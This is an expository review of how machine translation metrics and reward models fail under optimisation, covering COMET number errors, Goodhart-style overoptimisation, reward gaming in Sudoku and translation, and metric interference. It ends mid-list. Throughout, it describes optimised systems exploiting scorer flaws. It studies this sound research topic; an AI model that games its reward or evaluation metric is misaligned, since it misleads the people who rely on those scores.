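In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) tested COMET this way and found that it often selected translations with wrong numbers or names. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence in the WMT 2021 news test sets, in both directions between English and German. Their translation systems were fairly small networks, each trained on about 5.6 million sentence pairs.

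In one German source, Green left a band in 1970, three years after its founding. COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", while chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, selected a clumsier sentence with the right year. In another example, COMET selected a translation that misspelt Algerian President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene". In such cases, the correct number or name often appeared in most of the samples.

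To count these errors, Amrhein and Sennrich extracted the numbers automatically and checked every mismatch by hand, so that "15:00" for "3 pm" would not count as a mistake. The rate of genuine errors was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with a COMET model trained on ratings of whole translations, and 16.6% with one trained on MQM scores.

Beam search had the best automatic match for numbers of any machine output, so the errors under BLEU and chrF++ suggest that the samples are part of the problem. But all the metrics chose from the same samples, so the extra errors under COMET come from COMET itself. The figure for the MQM model is also relevant to Yan and colleagues' results. Their COMET reward, also trained on MQM scores, caused no collapse, but wrong numbers could have become more common without clearly affecting the average scores.

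MBR decoding unusually gives COMET machine translations in place of references, and this could have caused the errors. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by making small changes to a translation and measuring how much its average COMET score fell. The table shows how far the score fell when they changed a human translation and scored it against the 100 samples, using the COMET model trained on ratings.

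| Change | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit in a number | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| A whole number | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| One letter in a name | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| A whole name | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| One letter in an ordinary noun | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| A whole noun | 0.320 | 0.347 |
| The whole sentence, for an unrelated one | 1.277 | 1.560 |

A misspelt noun lowered the COMET score at least ten times as much as a wrong digit, although readers can often correct the spelling but cannot recover the digit. When two human references replaced the samples, the penalties grew but the imbalance remained. For German–English, a wrong digit lowered the score by 0.041 and a wrong letter in a noun lowered it by 0.410. The weakness is therefore in COMET itself and would also affect ordinary evaluation.

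COMET does penalize large errors, since the unrelated sentence lowered the score far more than any small change did. MBR decoding goes wrong when the candidates differ in several small ways at once. COMET can then score smooth wording with the wrong year higher than awkward wording with the right one, as apparently happened with the sentence about the band.

Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair the metric. They took translations from COMET's training data, altered a number or name in each, and lowered the human rating by a fixed penalty. They added about 61,000 of these synthetic examples to the original 640,000. With the largest of the three penalties they tried, the retrained COMET penalised most of these errors about as heavily as changes to nouns, or more heavily. Its agreement with human ratings on ordinary output hardly changed.

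Its choices improved less than its penalties. The automatic measure compares the numbers in the translation with those in the source and gives 100 for a perfect match.

| Output | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| MBR with COMET | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 |

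Retraining closed much of the gap with BLEU in German–English, where COMET also overtook chrF++, but it helped less in English–German. A wrong digit still lowered the score less than a wrong letter in a noun. Adding more synthetic examples did not help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's underlying language network represents different numbers too similarly, and that training on ratings cannot easily change this. They also note that other kinds of synthetic data might work better.

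### One metric or several

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested selection on translations from a large language model, using a much wider range of metrics. They gave Gemini 1.0 Pro five example translations and used epsilon sampling, which excludes very improbable tokens, to generate 128 translations of each sentence. The test sets covered 14 language pairs: English to and from German and Chinese, and English into ten other languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam.

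The experiments used 12 reference-based metrics for MBR decoding and five QE metrics for reranking. Every metric gave its highest average score to the translations selected with that metric. BLEURT's average rose from 77.3 with greedy decoding to 82.3, and xCOMET-XXL's from 82.3 to 89.9. Related metrics also tended to score each other's selections highly. For instance, the largest COMETKiwi model scored greedy decoding at 76.8 and the translations selected with xCOMET-XXL at 80.8.

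Kovacs and colleagues also combined metrics. In the simplest combination, they ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the candidate with the best average rank, so a metric with a wide range of scores couldn't dominate. The main combination used the metrics whose licences allow commercial use: MetricX, its QE version, COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi-1 and four word-matching metrics, plus versions of COMET for African and Indian languages where these applied. A method that needed less computation first kept the 32 candidates that QE metrics ranked highest, then used MBR decoding on those.

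Human annotators then marked errors in the translations using MQM, a professional-style method, for six language pairs with 400 source passages each. The same person marked all the translations of a given passage. The human error scores use the same scale as MetricX, so lower is better. The human scores in the table cover those six pairs, while the metric scores cover all 14.

| Output | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | chrF | Human error score |
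|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| MetricX alone | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE alone | 0.90 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MetricX | 0.66 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 50.7 | 1.53 |
| Combined metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 |
| Combined metrics without word matching | 0.97 | 85.8 | 79.7 | 56.1 | 1.28 |
| QE filter, then combined metrics without word matching | 0.91 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 1.27 |

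Selecting with MetricX removed more than half of the errors as measured by MetricX itself, but human raters found no reduction. Their error scores rose slightly, from 1.52 to 1.59, which was not a significant change. Reranking with MetricX-QE made the translations significantly worse.

xCOMET-XXL took no part in selecting any of these outputs, but it scored the MetricX selection 3.2 points above greedy decoding. It even placed that selection slightly above the output of the main combination, which the human raters clearly preferred. BLEURT and COMET-22 were less misled, since both scored the MetricX selection slightly below greedy decoding. Using a different learned metric as a check therefore helps in some cases but not in others.

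The problem is clearest in the Chinese–English results, where selecting translations with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.42 to 0.28 but raised accuracy errors from 1.72 to 2.57. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this preference for fluent but inaccurate candidates is one reason selection with a single metric failed to beat greedy decoding.

Results varied by language. For English–Hindi, selecting translations with MetricX lowered the human error score from 0.95 to 0.70. For English–German and Chinese–English, the raters also evaluated translations selected by other metrics.

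| Output | English–German human error score | Chinese–English human error score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| MetricX | 2.38 | 3.15 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 2.74 | 3.04 |
| COMETKiwi23-XXL | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| COMET-22 | 2.07 | 2.65 |
| Combined metrics | 1.89 | 2.49 |

These results differ from the earlier success with BLEURT but don't contradict it. The raters did not mark any translations selected by BLEURT alone, and the translation model, sampling and baseline were different. Greedy decoding from Gemini may also leave less room for improvement than beam search from a smaller network. The human reference translations had an error score of 1.80, worse than greedy decoding.

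The combined metrics lowered the human error score by 16% compared with greedy decoding, a significant improvement. MetricX still overestimated the gain. For the main combination, the MetricX error score fell by 0.49 and the human score by 0.25. However, the two averages cover different sets of languages.

The improvement depended on combining metrics that differ. Filtering with MetricX-QE before selecting with MetricX did no better than greedy decoding, because the two metrics are closely related. Leaving out the word-matching metrics made almost no difference, so COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi-1 and the regional metrics were apparently varied enough to offset each other's errors and those of MetricX.

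Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Aspects of Bias and Diversity in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give a mathematical reason why variety helps. Let t be the quality that humans would assign to a candidate, f₁ to fₙ the separate estimates of it, and f̄ their average. Then

(t − f̄)² = (1/n) Σ (t − fⱼ)² − (1/n) Σ (f̄ − fⱼ)²

The first term on the right is the average error of the separate estimates, which they call bias. The second is the spread of the estimates, which they call diversity. For the same average error, estimates that disagree more have a more accurate average.

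Suppose the true quality is 0.5. Two related metrics that estimate 0.7 and 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.065 and a spread of 0.0025, so their combined estimate of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625. Two unrelated metrics that estimate 0.7 and 0.4 have an average squared error of 0.025 and a spread of 0.0225, so their combined estimate of 0.55 has a squared error of 0.0025.

The formula applies both to one metric with several pseudo-references and to several metrics. It also shows that averaging cannot remove an error, such as a wrong year, that every estimate overlooks in the same way. Kamigaito and colleagues averaged the scores from copies of one metric trained from different random starting points, and report improved results. For translation, however, they used COMET-22 both to select the output and to evaluate it, so their result is weaker evidence than the human ratings from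 Kovacs and colleagues.

### MBR decoding in 2026

In more recent experiments, selecting translations with a metric still inflates that metric's score. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 translations of each sentence in the WMT 2022 English–German test set and selected among them with five metrics. The table shows the changes from the paper's baseline, which used the sampled outputs without MBR decoding. All scores are out of 100.

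| Selecting metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +4.9 |

Selecting translations with BLEURT raised BLEURT scores by 7.4 points but COMET scores by only 2.0, and BLEU fell. Selecting with COMET raised scores on COMETKiwi, a closely related metric, more than on BLEURT. Two variants of MBR decoding showed much the same pattern. Some of the gains may reflect better translation, since several metrics rose together, but this comparison has no human ratings to show how much.

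Soetedjo and colleagues argue that selecting from a larger pool is more likely to exploit the metric's quirks. Their results don't clearly support this for pseudo-references. When they increased the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 256 and kept the number of candidates the same, the gain in COMET grew from 7.2 to 8.0 points, but the average of the other metrics also improved. Adding candidates is probably riskier, because each one is another chance to find a translation that the metric overrates.

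Their proposed remedy treats the table of pairwise scores as a noisy signal. After standardising the scores, they use singular value decomposition to break the table into simple patterns, keep only the strongest ones, and choose the candidate with the best average in the simplified table. They report gains on metrics not used for selection, especially when they selected with a neural metric. The method should remove erratic individual scores. It seems less suited to a consistent mistake, such as too small a penalty for a wrong year, because it raises a candidate's scores against nearly every pseudo-reference and so becomes part of the patterns the method keeps.

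The experiment used the same small M2M100 model as the hub text study. It confirms that selection by BLEURT and COMET still favours those metrics, but it didn't count wrong numbers or names. Current language models may make such errors less often, leaving fewer among the candidates for a metric to select.

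## How score and quality come apart as optimisation increases

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates favours both good translations and translations that the metric overrates. Whether choosing from more candidates still improves quality depends on how large the metric's errors can get relative to the real differences in quality between candidates.

### Errors of ordinary size

A candidate's score S can be written as its quality Q plus an error E:

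S = Q + E

Suppose a translation's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0, and with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The variances add up to 1.25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates raises the score by an average of 2.51 × 1.118, or about 2.8.

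The share of this gain that is real quality depends on the variances:

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = 0.8s

The chosen candidate scores 2.80 above average, of which 2.24 is quality and 0.56 is error. Choosing with a perfect metric would have improved quality by 2.51. With 10,000 candidates, the score gain is 4.31, of which 3.45 is quality and 0.86 is error. The score overstates the improvement by a quarter in both cases, but choosing from more candidates still improves quality.

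Even a very noisy metric would help under these assumptions. With an error spread of 2 instead of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would gain 5.61 in score and 1.12 in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same formula and points out that if this kind of error were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. The paper's experiments found quality falling as the score rose, so there must be another problem.

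### Rare texts with very large errors

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a strange text with a quality of −3 and an error of +9. Its score is 6, which is higher than the score of almost every ordinary candidate.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one strange text | Average score of the chosen text | Average quality of the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.11 | 1.74 |
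| 1,000 | 63% | 5.13 | −0.83 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −3.00 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while quality rises at first and then collapses. A test on randomly chosen candidates would barely reveal this problem, because the strange texts lower the correlation between score and quality only from 0.89 to 0.86.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. With a normal distribution, this probability falls much faster. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error rather than from a good text with a moderate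 error.

Kwa and colleagues consider all texts that score above a threshold t. They assume that error and quality are independent and that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality. Then, as the threshold rises,

E[Q | Q + E ≥ t] → E[Q]

so extremely hard selection gives texts no better than unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality instead grows without bound.

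Universal translations resemble the heavy-tailed case, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. A heavy-tailed error has no upper limit, whereas BLEURT-20 scores stay roughly between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the extreme result. A bounded error can still make a bad translation win if it exceeds the differences between ordinary candidates. BLEURT scored the hotel review higher than most real translations.

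The theorem's independence assumption also fails for these texts, because the ones with the largest errors are useless as translations. Quality can therefore fall below the unselected average, as it does in the table.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee high quality either if error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality, but only texts within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Under very hard selection, one of these texts gets the highest score because error can greatly inflate only their scores. The chosen text's quality then can't exceed one standard deviation above average, however many candidates there are.

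### How far selection and training can move a system

The damage also depends on whether the optimiser can reach the strange texts. KL divergence gives a way to compare optimisers on this point. If Q(y) is the original system's probability of output y and P(y) is the probability after optimisation, then

KL = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Choosing the best of N samples gives a divergence of at most

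log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. It stays small because selection can only choose a text that has been sampled, so no text can become more than N times as likely as before.

For a system that always outputs the same sentence y, the divergence has a single term, log (1/Q(y)). If the sentence has 40 tokens and the original system gave each a probability of 0.1, its total probability Q(y) was 10⁻⁴⁰ and the divergence is 40 × log 10, or about 92 nats. The original system would need to generate about 10⁴⁰ translations to produce this sentence once. Best-of-1,000 selection can raise the sentence's probability to 10⁻³⁷ at most, so in practice it will never output the sentence.

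Training can reach an absurd translation that the metric scores highly because each step changes the distribution from which the next candidates are sampled. A candidate that shares only a few phrases with the absurd translation may score above average, and training then makes those phrases more likely. If the probability of each token gradually rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the whole sentence appears in about one sample in 68, and training can then reinforce it directly. This works only if the intermediate texts also score well.

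The divergence increases with the logarithm of n for best-of-n selection, and Gao and colleagues found that it increased roughly with the square of the number of steps for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They caution against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than selection for the same improvement, and some changes to a system add KL without affecting the reward. The gap between 5.9 and 92 nats therefore reflects which texts each method can reach, but not how much harm it does. Freitag and colleagues' reranking with QE metrics showed that selection can do plenty of harm with the texts available to it.

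### The 2022 curves and what followed

Gao and colleagues studied reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Measuring a decline in true quality would have required a great many human ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

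With d = √KL, the gold score relative to the starting model followed two curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The selection curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

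"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proposed its selection formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula held when tested with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies lowered β and so delayed or softened the decline. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than expected, as versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL.

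*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the 2022 selection curve, fitted about as well.

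Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The derivation treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and the data don't distinguish between the rest. At best, the data can therefore identify the highest of 2M draws, whose expected value grows roughly as √(2 log 2M). A separate argument shows that a KL divergence of K limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. Allowing much more KL than log M therefore adds risk but no achievable gain.

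Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the data don't distinguish between the two. Under either formula, each further gain takes many times more data.

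These experiments were far from the conditions under which translation systems collapsed. The largest selection used 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work. A smooth curve over a few nats can't rule out a sudden failure at 90 nats.

### Where the large errors come from

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues identify three sources of these errors: mislabelled training examples, accidental correlations in correctly labelled examples, and kinds of text that the examples don't cover. They demonstrated each by training a small network to complete Sudoku grids, where true quality is easy to check. The reward was a learned classifier's estimate of whether the grid was valid.

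To simulate mislabelling, the classifier's million training grids deliberately included 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. These 500 were the only ones that ended in the digit 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out grids but accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the completed grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. After ordinary training on the same positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% were valid.

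In the example of accidental correlation, nearly all the invalid training grids had a repeated digit among their last nine numbers. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy by relying on this, and the generator learned to avoid repeats in those positions. Early in training, 92.8% of the generator's grids without such repeats were still invalid.

In the missing-coverage case, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. During training, the reward rose above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of the completed grids were valid.

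Pang and colleagues trained a network on expert error annotations to predict whether each word in a Chinese–English translation was free of errors, then used its predictions as the reward to train a translation model. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, and late in training more than three quarters of the translations contained one. In another run, the model overused the word "conduct", writing, for example, that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. BLEU never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 after ordinary training.

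The coverage problem appeared when a smaller version of BLEURT-20 was used as the reward for German–English translation. The average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but repetition in translations of very long sources (over 180 tokens) also increased as training went on. Such text was rare in BLEURT's training data, where only 58 of the 247,157 translations repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences. On long sources, BLEURT gave translations with that much repetition an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for translations with little repetition.

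This weakens the earlier evidence that BLEURT is a fairly safe reward for translation into English, because a failure on long sentences can go unnoticed in an average over mostly short ones. The hotel review is probably a coverage failure too, though nobody has shown this.

Pang and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how common they are. In the Sudoku experiments they generally chose the settings that gave the highest reward, which makes gaming more likely. The experiments still show that accuracy on held-out examples is poor evidence that a metric is safe to use as a reward, because a fault that affects a tiny fraction of the test data can affect most of the output after training.

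### Accuracy and naturalness

Accuracy and naturalness, both parts of translation quality, may also conflict. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that no single metric can lead to translations that are both as accurate as possible and perfectly natural. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but doesn't convey that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" does but sounds odd.

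Accuracy here means the average score from a metric that compares the translation with the source, a reference or both. Naturalness is a property of the system's whole output, and it is perfect when nobody could distinguish a collection of the system's translations from text originally written in the target language. Formally, it is minus the statistical distance D between the distribution of the system's outputs and a chosen distribution of native text.

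Let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. By the theorem, A(N) never increases with N, and it is concave if D is convex in the system's output distribution. When accuracy is already near its maximum, a small further gain may therefore require a large loss of naturalness.

The first part of the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition, since a stricter requirement can't raise the maximum. It would also hold if the curve were flat and there were no conflict. The conflict comes from the extra assumption that what counts as natural English doesn't depend on the language being translated. To avoid a conflict, the outputs of the most accurate German–English system would have to match ordinary English text exactly by coincidence. Flamich and colleagues consider this exceedingly unlikely, which is reasonable, but it is an argument about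 languages and not a proof. It also doesn't establish how large the conflict is, though they expect it to be mild for close pairs such as Spanish and Catalan.

The theory predicts that when a system is over-fitted to an accuracy metric, the naturalness of its translations first rises and then falls. A weak system can become more accurate and more natural at once, so training on the metric improves both. Once the system is near the limit, it can become more accurate only by becoming less natural.

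Flamich and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 1.5 Flash generate 1,024 English–German translations of each sentence. They chose among these using a weighted sum of either COMET or chrF and the probability a language model gave the text, then varied the weight. The two scores traced a falling, concave curve. However, the method almost guarantees this result, because shifting weight from one score to the other never improves the first.

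Human ratings from WMT 2024 are better evidence. Accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the best English–German and Japanese–Chinese systems, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent. Unbabel's system had the best automatic scores and strong human accuracy ratings, but its fluency ratings were lower, and the raters judged other systems better overall. Flamich and colleagues say Unbabel's system was clearly optimised for COMET. This fits the prediction, but the evidence comes from a few systems that differ in many other ways.

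Kovacs and colleagues found the opposite when they selected Chinese–English translations with MetricX. Fluency errors fell and accuracy errors rose. The theory classes MetricX as an accuracy metric because it compares the translation with a source or reference. In practice it also rewards fluency, which Flamich and colleagues acknowledge is true of neural metrics in general. Over-optimising such a metric can therefore reduce either accuracy or naturalness, depending on which one the metric gives too much weight to.

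The theory also doesn't describe collapse very well. It assumes that a metric gives its best score to a translation with the right meaning, and it treats a high score as high accuracy, so a system that repeats the hotel review would count as accurate under BLEURT. The theory's definition of naturalness describes collapse better, because a collection that contains the same sentence hundreds of times looks nothing like ordinary German, even if the sentence is fluent and natural on its own.

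### From translation metrics to reward models

Much of this evidence comes from reward models, not translation metrics. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the two are very similar. Both score generated text in a way meant to match human judgement, and both can learn irrelevant patterns that a system then exploits. Yet researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, and fewer than 10% of citations in Gehrmann's analysis crossed between them.

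To show the drawback of this, he tested the 2022 version of COMETKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. The task was to pick which of two translations human raters had scored higher, and the table shows the percentage of correct choices on the difficult pairs.

| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
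| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

The small metric won clearly on English–Chinese and almost tied for first on English–German, but it did worst in both directions into English. In a second test, a dedicated metric was better than general language models at judging whether summaries were faithful to their articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, although human raters had agreed on only 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features, so they may also make similar mistakes.

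These tests support the claim that metrics and reward models do the same job. They don't show that the two fail in the same way under optimisation, because none of the texts came from a system trained against the scorer.

The selection argument also applies to other tasks, since nothing in it is specific to translation. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models for general instructions. Pang and colleagues found a coverage failure in summarisation. When faithfulness was rewarded, over 90% of summaries had at most two tokens. Gehrmann also cites studies in which reward models favoured long or confident answers and style over content. These biases resemble the smaller errors that selection by a metric lets through in translation. Liu and colleagues used a translation metric, MetricX, as a reward model, and their language models switched languages.

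There is less evidence that reward models have anything like a universal translation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. But sampling would miss a text with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so they also ran a program that searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence it found was extremely improbable and had only a moderately high reward. A model that output this sequence 1% of the time would be about 13 nats away from Llama, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

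Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might find more. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw a decline because error and quality were not independent, and the texts that gained most from error were also bad. If so, reward models can mislead training even if no single text scores highly everywhere.

In practice, a reward model also has more ways to be wrong than a translation metric. The metric can compare a translation with its source or a reference, while a reward model has to judge many tasks and often reflects one company's rules about what to refuse. But developers can retrain a reward model on new human judgements of the current model's output, as Gao and colleagues recommend. Yan and colleagues trained their system against a fixed BLEURT, which never received a corrected rating for the hotel review.

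Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and test new scorers on both kinds of benchmark. He doesn't conclude that the fields should merge, and he warns against replacing one with the other. A metric that has been used as a training target is unreliable for evaluating the result.

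## How optimised systems mislead evaluation, and how to notice

Published results seldom contain anything as obvious as the hotel review. More often, developers use the same metric, or a closely related one, to both build and evaluate a system. For example, a developer might filter the training data with COMETKiwi or pick each output with COMET, then report the gain on that metric or a similar one. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

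In ordinary evaluation, a metric M scores the output h(x) that a system gives for a source x, usually against a reference r. Under interference the output also depends on a metric M′:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ can be M itself or a metric that makes similar mistakes. Interference is direct when the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it affects the system's parameters through the training data or the reward. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and studied one case of each.

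### Filtering the training data

For the indirect case, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma language model four times, each time on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One set was random, and the other three contained the pairs that scored best on COMETKiwi, the QE version of xCOMET and the QE version of MetricX, respectively. No two of these three sets shared more than about 3% of their combined examples. The table shows English–Chinese results on the WMT 2023 test set. Lower MetricX scores are better.

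| Training data | COMETKiwi | xCOMET, QE | MetricX, QE | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 76.8 | 24.4 |
| Chosen by COMETKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 79.3 | 26.6 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 77.5 | 26.1 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 78.7 | 24.0 |

Each of the three filtering metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so the best filter depended on which metric was used for evaluation. Nearly all the scores were better than those for random data, so filtering probably did help. But a developer who had used MetricX for both filtering and evaluation would have concluded that MetricX was the best filter.

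The other directions support this much less. In English–German, German–English and Chinese–English, the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection had the best score in 26 of 27 comparisons, including those on the QE versions of xCOMET and MetricX. In German–English, the model trained on MetricX's selection scored worse on MetricX than the one trained on random data (7.34 compared with 5.94). Interference through data filtering therefore looks real but weak, and the quality of the selected data can easily outweigh it.

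### Choosing the outputs

The direct case used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel, the company that develops COMET and employs Pombal and colleagues. The model sampled 20 translations of each sentence, and MBR decoding chose among them. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Output | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
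| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

According to an earlier analysis that the study cites, a gain of more than one COMET point, such as the one in the second row, would normally mean that human raters prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell by 3.5 points, so it is hard to tell from these averages whether the translations got better.

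Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, chose the Chinese–English outputs, its own rating of them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual sentences. For an improvement that involved no metric, they went from the 7-billion-parameter Tower to the 70-billion-parameter one, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the gain came from MBR decoding with COMET instead, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, and COMET rose while chrF fell for roughly a third. COMET rose by almost 2 points on average even where chrF did not change.

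Real improvements could produce the same pattern, because COMET recognises good paraphrases and chrF doesn't. To test this explanation, the researchers turned to human ratings, using WMT 2024 data for English–Chinese. They compared two strong systems, GPT-4 and the larger Tower with COMET-based MBR decoding, with the same four others, none of which had used COMET. The distortion appeared again, with COMET giving Tower's translations a larger advantage than the human scores justified. This covers a single language pair, but it makes the paraphrase explanation much less likely.

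### Why another metric may not help

Evaluating with a metric that played no part in building the system, as is usually advised, works only if that metric makes different errors from the one used to build it. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores much as selecting with COMET did, though less strongly. BLEURT and COMET use different encoders but were trained on similar human ratings, and Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the two metrics' scores for individual translations.

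A developer could easily miss this distortion, because it shows up only when they compare the changes in COMET and chrF sentence by sentence. In the table above, selecting with BLEURT slightly lowered the average COMET score, and from that average alone, COMET seems to be a strict and independent check.

At WMT 2024, Tower with COMET-based MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but the human ranking did not confirm this. The organisers had compiled the automatic ranking with MetricX and COMETKiwi rather than COMET, but these metrics were evidently too closely related to COMET to correct the bias.

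### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. Interference changes how COMET scores relate to other metrics' scores, so the method learns the normal relationship from a system that used no metric and then estimates what COMET would have given without interference. On the WMT 2024 data it worked as follows:

1. They took translations of the test set that Tower had produced with greedy decoding, and scored them with COMET, chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
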